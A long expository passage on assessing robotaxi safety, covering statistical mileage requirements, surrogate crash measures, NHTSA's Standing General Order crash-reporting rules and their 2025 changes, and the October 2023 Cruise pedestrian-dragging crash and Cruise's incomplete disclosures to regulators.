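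When there have been no deaths, the worst prior has only two possibilities. With probability θ the car only just meets the goal, and otherwise it only just fails to match human drivers. Any car much worse than that would probably have killed somebody during the test, so a car that barely fails is the hardest to rule out. With goal g and human rate p, the confidence after n miles without a death is

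θe^(−gn) / (θe^(−gn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that a car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. A car that meets the goal has a 99% chance of driving that far without a death, while a car slightly worse than human drivers has a 47% chance. A record of no deaths over that distance therefore lowers the probability that the car is worse than human drivers from 10% to about 5%.

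An assessor who starts at 10% needs 476 million miles. Starting at even odds gives 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure.

The reduction from 275 million to 69 million miles depends on being 90% sure, before any road test, that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that stops the car when something goes wrong. The subsystem would use no machine learning, and engineers could verify it by conventional means. They would also consider how often similar systems with similar checks later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Robotaxis have little such history. The subsystem also has to recognise when to stop the car, which is difficult without learned perception.

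A death during the test greatly increases the number of miles this method requires. To support a rate of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, Zhao and colleagues require 3.88 billion miles, against 1.15 billion with a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. The requirement is higher because of the method's floor of one death in 10^15 miles. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal would almost never kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that the car misses the goal. If the floor were a thousand times higher, the same formula would give about 2.2 billion miles. It is uncomfortable that the answer depends this much on a rate nobody can measure.

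Even careful users can misapply the method. The worst prior for one question is not the worst for another, and Zhao and colleagues show that reusing it leads to overly optimistic results. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independent tests can also make the results extremely optimistic. A hundred million dry miles in Phoenix, for example, contain very few independent tests of how a car handles a flooded street. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that once an assessor allows for such dependence, more successes in a row can eventually reduce conservative confidence.

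These ideas grew out of a 1990s argument over computers in airliners. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) recounts how researchers pointed out that affordable amounts of test operation could never demonstrate the required safety, so part of the confidence had to come from elsewhere. The same paper describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys in stages and makes claims only about the near future. Such claims are easier to support, as the gamma example shows. After 200 million miles without a death, the analyst with the middle prior would give a 97% chance of no deaths in the next 10 million miles, but only a 50% chance of none in the next 300 million. A small fleet can therefore start on modest evidence and grow as its record does, though some people on the road will be exposed to a car that later proves unsafe.

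### When the software changes

All of these calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging driver. If each software release counts as a new driver, the mileage count restarts with every release. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) sorted 648 Waymo crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026 into three software versions, covering an estimated 116 million miles, or an average of 39 million per version. Even with no deaths, 39 million miles is only enough to rule out death rates above 7.7 per 100 million miles, seven times the human rate. A company that improved its software often could therefore never show that it is safe, and leaving known faults unfixed would make it easier to do so.

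Pooling all the releases solves that problem but can hide a release with a higher crash rate. For example, release A might drive 180 million miles with 36 serious-injury crashes, and release B might then drive 20 million miles with 10.

| | Miles | Serious-injury crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release A | 180 million | 36 | 0.20 |
| Release B | 20 million | 10 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 200 million | 46 | 0.23 |

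If human drivers had 0.40 such crashes per million miles on these roads, the pooled record would look excellent even though B, the release now on the road, is worse than they are. Counting each release's crashes separately would reveal the decline, because a release as good as A would have less than a 1% chance of 10 or more crashes in 20 million miles. Counting deaths would not reveal it, because even if B's death rate had also risen two and a half times, from 0.5 to 1.25 per 100 million miles, there would still be a 78% chance of no deaths in its first 20 million miles.

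Outsiders can rarely calculate a separate crash rate for each software release, because fleet-wide mileage milestones don't show how many miles were driven on each one. The study of Waymo's crashes had to estimate exposure from the company's published milestones and divide it among four cities. Its plausible range of 100 to 130 million miles gives a rate of 5.0 to 6.5 reported crashes per million miles. With 648 crashes, chance variation is only about 8% either way, so the missing mileage data cause more uncertainty than the randomness of the crashes.

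Miles driven on an old release can count toward a new one if the company can defend a link between them. Zhao and colleagues discuss two such links. The company might argue that an unchanged safety subsystem catches most dangerous errors, so the overall death rate stays roughly constant while the learned software changes. They accept this argument only as a first approximation, since retraining also changes which errors the subsystem has to catch. Alternatively, the company can state how confident it is that the new release is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old release has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough to support the claim at 95% confidence under the strong prior.

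| Confidence that the new release is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt about whether the new release is at least as safe as the old one adds 19 million miles to the requirement, nearly five weeks of Waymo's driving. At 80% confidence, the new release needs more miles than the old one did. This is because the old release started with 90% prior confidence in the engineering goal, while the new one has only the weaker assurance that it is probably no worse. In the worst case, the old release was nearly perfect and the new one is just below the human standard. A longer clean record for the old release does not rule this out, and beyond a certain point it makes this case more likely.

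To support 99% confidence, engineers can replay situations that the old release handled and look for differences. Replays cannot reveal a new error in a situation the fleet has never recorded, and the statistical method cannot be used to decide how much confidence to place in them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites recent extensions of the method that combine miles from before a change with evidence of improvement or of freedom from faults.

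### Events that stand in for deaths

The practical solution is to count more common events. Showing a 20% improvement in reported injuries takes 161 million miles. Waymo drives that far in about 40 weeks, so each software release can have its own count.

Injury counts can be used to estimate deaths only if the ratio of injuries to deaths is stable. In 2013, American drivers had about 71 reported injuries for every death. A fleet with 80% fewer injuries will cause 80% fewer deaths only if its ratio is also about 71 to 1. Suppose its software is very good at avoiding minor rear-end collisions but sometimes fails to see pedestrians at night, so that there are only 14 injuries for every death. It would have 15.4 injuries and 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, the same death rate as human drivers. Checking the ratio directly requires counting deaths, which are so rare that the fleet would have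 to drive far more miles. Counting only severe injuries, or crashes violent enough to set off an airbag, makes the assumption of a stable ratio easier to accept but also requires more miles than counting all injuries.

Near misses are even more frequent, but less closely related to deaths. A common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) points out that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that researchers disagree on which values indicate danger.

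With extreme value theory, a branch of statistics first used for rare events such as floods, an analyst can do without a fixed threshold. The analyst takes the most dangerous encounters, for instance the shortest time to collision in each hour of driving, and fits a curve to them. Extending the curve to zero seconds gives an estimated collision rate, even if the data contain no collisions. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes studies of ordinary driving in which this method gave collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, from far fewer miles than a conventional test would need. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reports that Anis and colleagues applied a similar method in 2025 to sensor data from automated vehicles on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

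*Simulating the Unseen* objects that the result depends on strong, hard-to-verify assumptions about the shape of the curve beyond the data. The method also treats a collision as a near miss that went slightly further. That is reasonable for a driver who brakes a little late, but a car running learned driving software may fail to detect a pedestrian and hit her at full speed after thousands of hours without a near miss. If the time to collision comes from the car's own perception, there is no value for a pedestrian it fails to detect. The curve also ends at the collision, so estimating deaths requires a further model of impact speed and injury.

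Records that mix different kinds of failure can also mislead assessors. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that allows or blocks each planned manoeuvre. It can fail by blocking a safe manoeuvre or by allowing a dangerous one, and their invented log of 50,000 decisions contains two failures of each kind. A coarser log would show four failures without separating the two kinds. They found that even assessors who try to use such coarse data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The more detailed log is harder to produce, because judging a blocked manoeuvre takes the same kind of simulated replay as judging a test driver's takeover.

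## Federal crash reports since 2021

Counting injuries or airbag deployments instead of deaths works only if every company reports those crashes on the same terms. In the United States, NHTSA has collected these reports since June 2021 under its Standing General Order 2021-01 (SGO). IIHS (2026), an insurer-funded road-safety institute, calls the SGO the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation.

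Before 2021, NHTSA learned of such crashes from the press, the police or companies that chose to tell it. Manufacturers also filed "early warning" reports, but according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, these came only every three months, omitted deaths unless a third party had alleged a defect, and did not show whether a car had ADS. NHTSA's July notice, *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), describes the SGO as an enforcement tool. The agency wants to hear about crashes quickly so that it can find defects and, if necessary, get cars recalled. Researchers also use SGO reports to measure how safe robotaxis are, though NHTSA did not design them for that purpose.

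### From crash to report

The SGO applies only to companies that NHTSA has served with it. NHTSA had served 108 companies in June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and the list now has 106. They include carmakers, ADS developers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as Nvidia. A start-up has no duty to report until NHTSA adds it to the list. The SGO also covers Level 2 driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed but a person must watch the road throughout.

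The third amended text took effect on June 16, 2025. It defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A robotaxi can be involved in a crash without touching anything. For example, when a robotaxi stops abruptly and the car behind it swerves into a third car, the robotaxi counts as involved if anyone alleges that its braking contributed.

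A crash is reportable only if the ADS was engaged during it or in the 30 seconds before it, though a failed attempt to engage the ADS also counts. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA explains that the 30 seconds allow for the handover between human and machine and for confusion about which of them is driving. The rule applies with or without a safety driver in the car, so the reports mix test cars with driverless ones. If a remote driver takes over from the ADS and hits a fence 20 seconds later, the crash meets the engagement test. If the collision comes after 40 seconds and nobody has tried to re-engage the ADS, the wording of the SGO does not require a report.

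A company's duty to report begins when it has "notice" of the crash, which means information from any source in any form, such as a newspaper story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. The company must report this information even if it has not verified it, but it does not have to look for more. If a friend drives a sore passenger to hospital the next morning and nobody tells the company, the crash data will not include the hospital visit.

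A company has five calendar days to report a crash that has any of these outcomes:

- a death
- a trip to hospital for medical treatment
- a vehicle striking a vulnerable road user, a category that covers pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and even people on tractors
- an airbag deployment
- a vehicle being towed away, if the crash involved an ADS car

A crash outcome counts no matter which vehicle or person it affects, so a robotaxi company must file a report within five days even if only the other car needs a tow truck.

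For less serious ADS crashes, the company must file a monthly report if it reasonably expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, it must file only if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. The company must therefore file a report when a robotaxi scrapes a bollard, even if the repair costs $200.

After a five-day report, the company must file an update if it receives materially new information about any of nine items: the vehicle identification number, whether automation was engaged, the source of the information, the highest alleged severity, the damage to its vehicle, that vehicle's movement before the crash, airbag deployment in any vehicle, the availability of data, and the narrative. The ODD and the software version are not on this list. A company that discovers it gave the wrong software version should tell NHTSA under a separate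 instruction about errors. Companies do not have to update monthly reports.

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of as much as $27,874 a day for each violation. The total for a connected set of violations cannot exceed $139,356,994. Even at the full daily rate, penalties for a single unreported crash would take more than 13 years to reach that maximum. NHTSA can also ask the Justice Department to sue for the missing information.

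### What changed in June 2025

NHTSA first amended the SGO in August 2021, when it opened an online portal for the reports. The *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) took effect on May 15, 2023. The third amendment made the largest cuts to what companies must report.

| | Second amended SGO | Third amended SGO |
|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | Report in one day, update within ten | Report in five days |
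| Vulnerable road user | Report in one day if the crash involved one | Report in five days if a vehicle struck one |
| Airbag deployment, or tow-away in an ADS crash | Report in five days | Report in five days |
| Tow-away in a Level 2 crash, with no other trigger | Report in five days | No report |
| Less serious ADS crashes | Monthly report of every crash | Monthly report if the crash passes the damage test |
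| Same crash known to several companies | Each reports it | One reports it, unless another has materially different information |
| Month without a crash | Company confirms that it has nothing to report | No report |

The longer deadline seems to have had few drawbacks. Companies had complained that the one-day rule forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly serious crash.

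The damage test matters more for crash counts. Suppose a robotaxi is waiting at a red light when a van rolls into its rear bumper. Nobody is hurt, both vehicles drive away, and the repair costs $800. If this happened in April 2025, the company had to report it by May 15. By July 2025, it no longer had to report such a crash, because the damage was under $1,000 and the robotaxi struck nothing.

Suppose a fleet had 200 crashes in the six months before the change, and 70 of them were like this one. If it drives just as far and just as well in the next six months, it will again have 200 crashes but report only 130, a drop of 35%. If it doubles its mileage instead, it will have 400 crashes, twice as many as before, but report 260, an increase of only 30%.

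The change also affects minor injuries. In 2021, NHTSA described the monthly report as covering crashes with personal injury or property damage, but the current text mentions only property damage. If the van's bump gives the robotaxi's passenger a stiff neck and she goes home instead of to hospital, the company no longer has to report the crash. NHTSA said in its May 2026 notice that companies must still report more severe crashes, "such as when there is an injury", but the SGO itself requires a report for an injury only if someone goes to hospital.

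NHTSA introduced the test to filter out crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary car, because reports of minor bumps seldom led to an investigation. The agency concedes that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary. For example, a robotaxi might stop unnecessarily where following drivers don't expect it. The exemption also covers moving cars, such as a robotaxi that brakes for a shadow and gets a light bump from behind. A single bump of this kind is weak evidence of a fault in the driving software, but fifty at similar junctions could reveal one, and companies no longer have to report them to NHTSA.

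Researchers can avoid most of the problem by counting only ADS crashes that involved a death, a hospital trip, an airbag deployment or a tow-away. Companies had to report all of these both before and after June 2025, and only the deadlines changed. Researchers must still match duplicate reports of the same crash, which were more common under the old rules. This method excludes much of the data, but the remaining crashes are the ones most closely related to serious harm.

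### The confidential fields and Tesla's narratives

NHTSA treats most of a crash report as public, because similar information about ordinary crashes is available from the police. To claim confidentiality for the software version, the ODD answer or the narrative, a company ticks a box beside the field. The portal then hides the entire version or ODD answer, but in the narrative the company must bracket the words it wants hidden. The company must also send the agency's lawyers a justification, a certificate, and copies of the report with and without the redactions. NHTSA tells companies to keep their claims narrow and warns that it may reject them. If the company has filed its request properly, the material stays confidential until the agency's chief counsel decides.

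NHTSA also removes some details itself to protect privacy. The public file gives the month of a crash but not the day, and leaves out the last six digits of the vehicle identification number. This makes it harder to match a report to a police record or news story that could fill in a missing narrative.

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. It asked NHTSA to withhold parts of its crash reports, and the narratives became public only in May 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting on the narratives, describes two crashes in which a remote worker was driving the car, two others in which the robotaxi clipped another vehicle's mirror, and one in which it hit a dog that ran into the road.

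One of the remotely driven crashes happened in July 2025, but outsiders did not learn until about ten months later that a person had driven the car into a fence. Until then, anyone studying Tesla's record could have counted the crash as evidence about its driving software. The structured fields can show where a crash happened and what the car hit, but determining whether the software made a mistake usually requires a description of the events.

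In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details are trade secrets but argues that an account of a crash on a public road should carry "a heavy presumption of transparency". NHTSA replies that federal law on confidential business information prevents it from sharing the material even with state governments. That law is a good reason not to publish a valid trade secret, but it does not explain why a description of a car hitting a fence would be one. The later release suggests that at least some of Tesla's text did not need lasting protection.

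### Totals, and what they leave out

Two papers by NHTSA analysts, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) and *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026), cover the SGO's first four years, July 2021 to June 2025. Both use 1,493 separate crashes in which an ADS was engaged within the 30-second window. Espeland states that the figures are descriptive and are not a claim about safety. Under the third amendment, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged ADS crashes and 787 alleged Level 2 crashes between June 2025 and the end of the year.

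ADS crashes averaged about 31 a month in the first period and about 80 in the second, even though the new rules exempt many minor crashes. The most likely reason is that robotaxi fleets grew, but the SGO data can't confirm this because they don't include mileage or the number of vehicles. The two totals add up to about 2,000 crashes, but that figure mixes two definitions and combines crashes that analysts had reviewed with unverified allegations.

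The June edition of NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the reports, included data up to May 15, 2026. According to the page, companies sometimes classified Level 2 systems as ADS, or the reverse, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct this. The page's charts also leave out reports that give the type of automation as "Unknown, see Narrative". If the company has redacted the narrative, the public cannot use it to find out the type.

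Comparisons between robotaxis and ordinary cars with driver assistance are especially unreliable. A robotaxi company owns or closely monitors its cars, whose sensors usually record a crash in detail. A manufacturer of privately owned cars may learn of a crash from a customer weeks later, or not at all. The robotaxi company can therefore appear less safe because it records more of its crashes. NHTSA advises caution even when comparing companies of the same kind, since their cars drive different distances in different places.

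The SGO also does not require companies to report events that don't end in a crash. These include a robotaxi running a red light, passing a stopped school bus or blocking a fire engine without causing a collision. They also include near misses and a remote assistant's advice to a car that then completes its trip safely. NHTSA can learn of such events from complaints and the press, and it may open an investigation without an SGO report. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), a Bloomberg article, mentions that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars had driven through construction zones at speed. A fleet could do this many times without its operator having to file a crash report, as long as no crash occurred.

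The missing mileage is less of a problem for NHTSA, whose staff use the reports to spot trends and choose crashes to examine more closely. They can then inspect the vehicle and the site, demand more information from the company, or open a formal defect investigation. Between June 2025 and July 2026, follow-up with companies contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls, counting ADS and Level 2 systems together. These totals are reasonable evidence that the SGO helps to find defects, since one well-documented crash can expose a fault whatever the fleet's mileage, but they don't show whether robotaxis in general have become safer or more dangerous.

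### The 2026 renewal

The third amended SGO runs for three years from April 24, 2025. NHTSA separately needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect the information, because nobody has to answer a federal request that lacks a valid OMB number. OMB granted a three-year extension in March 2023. In March 2026, NHTSA invited comments on extending the approval for another three years. It received fourteen comments and announced on May 26 that it would submit the request with the SGO unchanged.

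The request has to include an estimate of the work involved. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year, taking about two hours each.

| Type of report | Expected per year |
|---|---|
| ADS, five-day | 2,810 |
| ADS, monthly | 2,615 |
| ADS, updates | 112 |
| Level 2, five-day | 3,704 |
| Level 2, updates | 333 |

The total is 19,208 hours, down from 31,319 under the previous version, at a labour cost of about $2.4 million. That averages roughly $22,000 for each of the expected 110 companies, although a few large fleets will do much of the work.

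These estimates look high. The 517 ADS crashes reported in the second half of 2025 work out to about 950 a year, while NHTSA's estimate is 5,425. Fleets are growing and the approval would cover three years, but crashes would have to rise more than fivefold to reach that number. For Level 2, the agency says its estimate is consistent with the reports it has received, yet the 787 crashes reported over the same period work out to about 1,440 a year. If the true workload is nearer to the 2025 figures, there is more room for additional reporting than the estimate of 19,208 hours suggests.

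Most commenters supported the renewal but wanted changes. Consumer Reports had already objected when the third amendment came out. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), it welcomed the survival of the SGO, which one of President Trump's transition teams had reportedly recommended abolishing. But it said that many companies had drastically underreported crashes and that the amendment did nothing about this.

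In its 2026 comment, Consumer Reports blames the definition of notice. A manufacturer can have the technology to receive data from its cars and still not use it to look for crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, found an example in two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford collected data to evaluate the system but had not designed the data collection to transmit crash information. It learned of one death two weeks later from social media, and of the other a month later from the investigators. Consumer Reports wants to require any company technically able to monitor its cars to identify and report crashes.

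NHTSA kept its definition of notice, replying that it already includes information from any source, not only data sent by the car. This does not answer the objection that companies can avoid receiving the information. The problem is much smaller for robotaxis, because their operators need to know where the cars are and whether they can continue. It could still affect the reporting of injuries that become apparent after a passenger has left.

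Other commenters wanted someone to verify the reports independently. NHTSA answered that verification would delay the reports, and that it had deliberately asked for unverified allegations so that it could investigate while evidence was fresh. It compares the reports with police records, press coverage and consumer complaints to check whether companies omit crashes. This comparison can reveal an omitted crash that attracted attention, but probably not a minor one that only the company recorded.

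NHTSA also refused to collect near misses or mileage. It reasoned that near misses would add to the reporting burden and that mileage would change the purpose of the SGO, which it calls an early-warning mechanism and not a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The refusal makes more sense for near misses, since companies would first have to agree on what counts as one. A monthly mileage total is a single number that any robotaxi operator already has. Without it, researchers have to rely on figures that companies choose to publish, or on state records that cover only part of a fleet's driving.

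### From an order to a regulation

As of its July 2026 notice, NHTSA was developing a proposed rule that would add the SGO's requirements to its permanent regulations. The public would be able to comment on the reports' scope, which the agency declined to reconsider during the renewal. NHTSA has said it will re-examine the 30-second window as part of the rulemaking and would welcome research on it.

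Separately, NHTSA announced on March 10, 2026, that it was starting work on performance requirements for how ADS must drive. It expects these to become one or more federal safety standards. Such standards need objective tests so that manufacturers can check for themselves whether a car complies. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, told Bloomberg in July that the agency would first seek comments on which "behavioral competencies" a car should have and how to measure them. He hopes to finish before the end of President Trump's current term.

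The agency is also revising older standards that assume a human driver. Its 2026 proposals cover gear displays, windscreen wiping and defrosting, the placement of tyre information and the design of brake controls. These changes would make it easier to sell cars without a steering wheel or pedals, but they do not set a standard for how well the ADS drives. Until the performance requirements exist, NHTSA deals with poor driving by an ADS mainly by identifying it as a defect after it has appeared on the road. It therefore depends on what companies report and what other people notice.

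## The Cruise crash of October 2023 and what regulators were shown

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another driver had just knocked into its path. The car stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. NHTSA relies on companies to report crashes, but Cruise's first two reports to the agency did not mention the dragging. Three weeks after the crash, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company's robotaxi service never resumed.

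Most of the evidence comes from an inquiry that Cruise and GM paid for. They hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine Cruise's dealings with regulators, and Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) on January 25, 2024. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and its published analysis has many redactions. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He is more critical of the car's design than Exponent is.

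### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m., the empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light to cross Market Street, and a Nissan was waiting in the lane to its left. The light turned green and both cars set off. A pedestrian then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and later fled.

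| Seconds before (−) or after the Cruise car hit her | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The ADS commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
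| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph | Rising |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop | 0 |

The ADS had tracked the pedestrian for 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. A driver surprised at night takes two to three seconds to respond and would then have needed just over a second to stop, but the Cruise car hit her only 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. The argument that the software could not have avoided her is weaker. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car's collision would have prevented it. She had only just landed in the lane at that moment, so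 the ADS would have had no time to detect her there, but the Nissan had hit her two seconds earlier. Exponent nevertheless wrote that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with its calculation.

Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating before anyone was hurt. It more than doubled its speed in the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian spent crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be clear by the time the car arrived. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. After the Nissan hit her, the ADS recognised her only intermittently. It finally braked because something unidentified was in the road ahead.

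### Why the car moved again

The response of Cruise's software to a collision depended partly on where on the car the impact had occurred, which it determined from its record of nearby objects just before the impact. The pedestrian was so low and close that the car's body hid most of her from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. Only her raised leg, bent out toward the next lane, was in view. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. It then began an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre meant to take the car out of traffic, instead of an emergency stop.

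The car was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software rejected the car's position as a stopping place. The car was stationary for a twentieth of a second before it started moving towards another stopping place.

The car stopped again without detecting the woman underneath, although one of its side cameras had her lower legs in view the whole time. Her body resisted the car's motion, so one rear wheel's rotation no longer matched the others'. This put the automated driving system (ADS) into a degraded state that triggered the stop. Otherwise the car might have kept going for up to 100 feet.

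Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The error was in the software's estimate of the woman's position. The software had also failed to classify her as a pedestrian, but this did not affect its response, because after a collision it treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. A log of malfunctions could have been empty that night, and a count of system failures may likewise miss the insufficiencies that researchers found in California's disengagement reports.

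Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman argues that the ADS should at least have needed a remote assistant's approval to move, since it had just lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away. Staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then. The car was pulling over to try to reach a minimal risk condition, but with a person underneath, it would have been much safer to stay in the lane.

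### The recordings and who knew

Cruise soon had several recordings of the crash, and most of them ended before the dragging.

| Recording | When it was ready | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 3-second clip for remote assistants | Seconds after the impact | The collision only |
| 14-second video | Within minutes | The Nissan's impact and the pedestrian's fall into the Cruise car's path, but no dragging |
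| 21-second "Media Video" | 10:04 p.m. | The 14-second video at a slower speed, ending at about the Cruise car's impact |
| 45-second "Full Video" from nine cameras | 2:14 a.m. | The whole crash, including the dragging |

The system notified Cruise staff at 6:28 a.m., after it had processed all the car's other data, instead of as soon as the Full Video was ready.

Earlier clues included a trail of blood along the car's path, which a contractor at the scene photographed. According to Cruise's notes from interviews held more than a week later, one remote assistant had seen the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard bumps, and another had seen the car pulling over. Koopman infers that the remote team seemed to know of the dragging almost immediately. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either assistant. The notes show only that team members noticed the impact and the movement, but it would still have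 been worth asking them about it that night.

At 3:45 a.m. an engineer worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had probably moved one or two car lengths with the pedestrian underneath. He told colleagues in a chat channel with 77 members. By 7 a.m., Cruise had discussed the dragging at two meetings, one of them for its senior leadership.

Cruise had already told journalists that the car came to a complete stop immediately after the impact, and its leaders decided not to correct this. Staff repeated the claim and showed reporters the Media Video into the afternoon to rebut early stories that blamed Cruise for the first collision. The footage was genuine and did rebut those stories, but it misled viewers because of where it ended. A data recorder that met only California's definition would have left a similar gap, because the definition doesn't require it to capture anything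 after the collision.

### What the agencies saw

Cruise planned to play the Full Video at its October 3 meetings and wait for questions, an approach staff described as letting the video speak for itself.

In notes written before the 10:30 a.m. NHTSA meeting, Cruise described the car's renewed movement as the "Biggest issue candidly". The engineer presenting the video had a bad internet connection, and he paused it after the impact to take questions and never resumed. Nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the complete file at 1:40 p.m., and an NHTSA official later said the agency had learned of the dragging only from that file.

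Cruise and the DMV disagree about what Cruise showed at their meeting an hour later. The DMV maintains that the footage ended at the car's first stop and that Cruise disclosed no further movement. Most of the Cruise employees present recalled the presenter playing the Full Video, with interruptions, but one shared the DMV's recollection. Examining the presenter's computer did not settle the matter. Quinn Emanuel thinks that Cruise played or tried to play the Full Video, but that connection problems may well have kept the DMV from seeing the dragging. On either account, Cruise did not tell the DMV about the dragging.

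The DMV asked for footage on October 10. Three days later, Cruise showed it a longer recording from six cameras, without the lower front views that showed the impact and pullover most clearly. Officials insisted on the nine-camera version, which Cruise uploaded the same day. The DMV said it had by then learned of the pullover from another government agency.

On October 3, the CPUC received only a text message and a phone call. The Cruise employee who called says he offered to show the video and the CPUC's analyst declined. She stated in a sworn declaration that he did not offer. Internal messages from October 10 and 24 support his version, although they record only what Cruise staff believed. The CPUC received the video on October 19, with a written account that mentioned the pullover but not the dragging.

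San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials saw the Full Video that afternoon without technical trouble. They noticed the second movement, asked for replays and questioned Cruise about it. Two Cruise employees who were also seeing the video for the first time noticed the movement too. The recording was therefore clear enough to understand if it played to the end and people were watching. Some DMV officials may have looked away in shock when the Nissan hit the pedestrian.

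Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise was unlikely to send NHTSA a video that it was trying to hide from the DMV. However, colleagues recalled a Cruise employee saying after the DMV meeting that "we dodged a bullet", and nobody contacted the DMV that day to make sure it understood. Poor coordination explains much of what happened in the meetings, but it explains Cruise's silence afterwards less well.

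### The written reports

Under the SGO, Cruise's first report was due within a day and was supposed to describe events before, during and after the crash. A Cruise paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the report, and the managers who reviewed the draft did not add the dragging. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m. on October 3, about an hour after sending NHTSA the Full Video.

Before filing the update due within ten days, the paralegal asked colleagues for any news, particularly about the pedestrian's condition. One answered "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no medical news. The paralegal took this to mean there were no updates at all and filed the same narrative again. The third report, on November 3, was the first to state that the car had pulled the pedestrian forward. GM and Cruise's chief legal officer had pressed for the addition.

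NHTSA held a complete video but an incomplete written account of the crash. A researcher who had only the written account would have learned that a human driver had knocked a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi, which braked but could not avoid hitting her. The event would look the same in a crash count whether the car then stayed still or dragged her. Cruise filed no narrative collision report with the DMV because it understood the requirement to apply only to cars operating under testing permits, and this car was operating under a deployment permit.

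### Permits, penalties and the end of the service

The DMV's order of October 24, 2023 suspended Cruise's permits. It told Cruise to stop driverless operation until it had corrected the deficiencies, but allowed it to test with safety drivers. Cruise also called the action a suspension, while the California State Assembly later called it both a suspension and a revocation, perhaps because Cruise never regained the permits. The DMV gave two grounds, the car's behaviour around the pedestrian and Cruise's failure to disclose the pullover. At the time, the DMV had no formal power to impose the more limited restrictions that it adopted in 2026.

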